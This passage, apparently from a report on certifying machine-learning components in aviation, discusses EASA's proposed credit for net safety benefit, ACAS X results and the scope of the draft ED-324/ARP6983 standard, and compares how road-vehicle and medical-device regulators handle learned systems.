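Safety assessments traditionally consider what happens when a system fails and give no credit for the accidents it prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that, under Proposed Issue 03, a component shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would judge each case. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no component's assurance level could fall below a set minimum.

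The argument for approving a system that introduces some new risks is that people also die when a useful system is refused. In simulations, ACAS X caused some near-collisions but more than halved the total number. A regulator who considered only the near-collisions it caused would have kept the more dangerous system.

The benefit is difficult to prove, because the rarer an error already is, the more landings it takes to show that a new system does better. The credit is therefore easiest to justify where present performance is poor, as with fighter pilots who lose consciousness, and hardest on airliners, where very little risk remains. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the component's benefit is used to justify a lower assurance level, which means less scrutiny of that same component.

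A lower level could also bring some components within the scope of ED-324/ARP6983. The draft standard excludes Level B components, and a one-step reduction would give them the rigour of Level C. However, the standard sets its limit by the outcome of the hazard assessment, which a net benefit does not change. EASA and the committees would have to agree on whether the credit brings these components into scope.

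The three positions also lead to different decisions about the same component. Suppose a learned system that warns crews of obstacles on the runway prevents nine accidents and causes one that nobody can trace to a requirement. The strictest position rules out the system. Bounded uncertainty allows it if the developer has shown that such errors are rare enough within the declared conditions. Credit for a net benefit could allow it on somewhat weaker evidence. The accident it causes might harm people who would not have been harmed in the other nine, and no calculation settles how much that should matter.

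### Road vehicles and medical devices

Regulators in other sectors face the same four obstacles but can draw on different evidence. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no federal agency has to accept a complete safety argument before a sale. Driving is at least as open-ended a task to specify as air traffic control, and a driving policy trained by RL needs a reward that balances progress against risk. Explanations are useful mainly to engineers and investigators, because a passenger has no time to act on one. Cars have an advantage in that fleets can record millions of miles of ordinary driving, and a car can usually stop when its system cannot interpret a situation.

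Medical regulators often have an independent answer to compare with the output. A biopsy can show whether a scan contained a tumour, so developers can measure a detector's errors without specifying what a tumour looks like. Most approved products learn from labelled examples, which makes reward design less urgent, although the insulin experiments show that it quickly becomes a problem again when a system chooses treatments. A clinical trial can also support a device that nobody can explain, as London argued for aspirin. The data remain a weakness, because a model may perform worse at a hospital with different patients or equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with the device, then make those changes without a new application. The draft aviation standard instead requires a model to stay frozen in operation and a retrained version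 to have new evidence.
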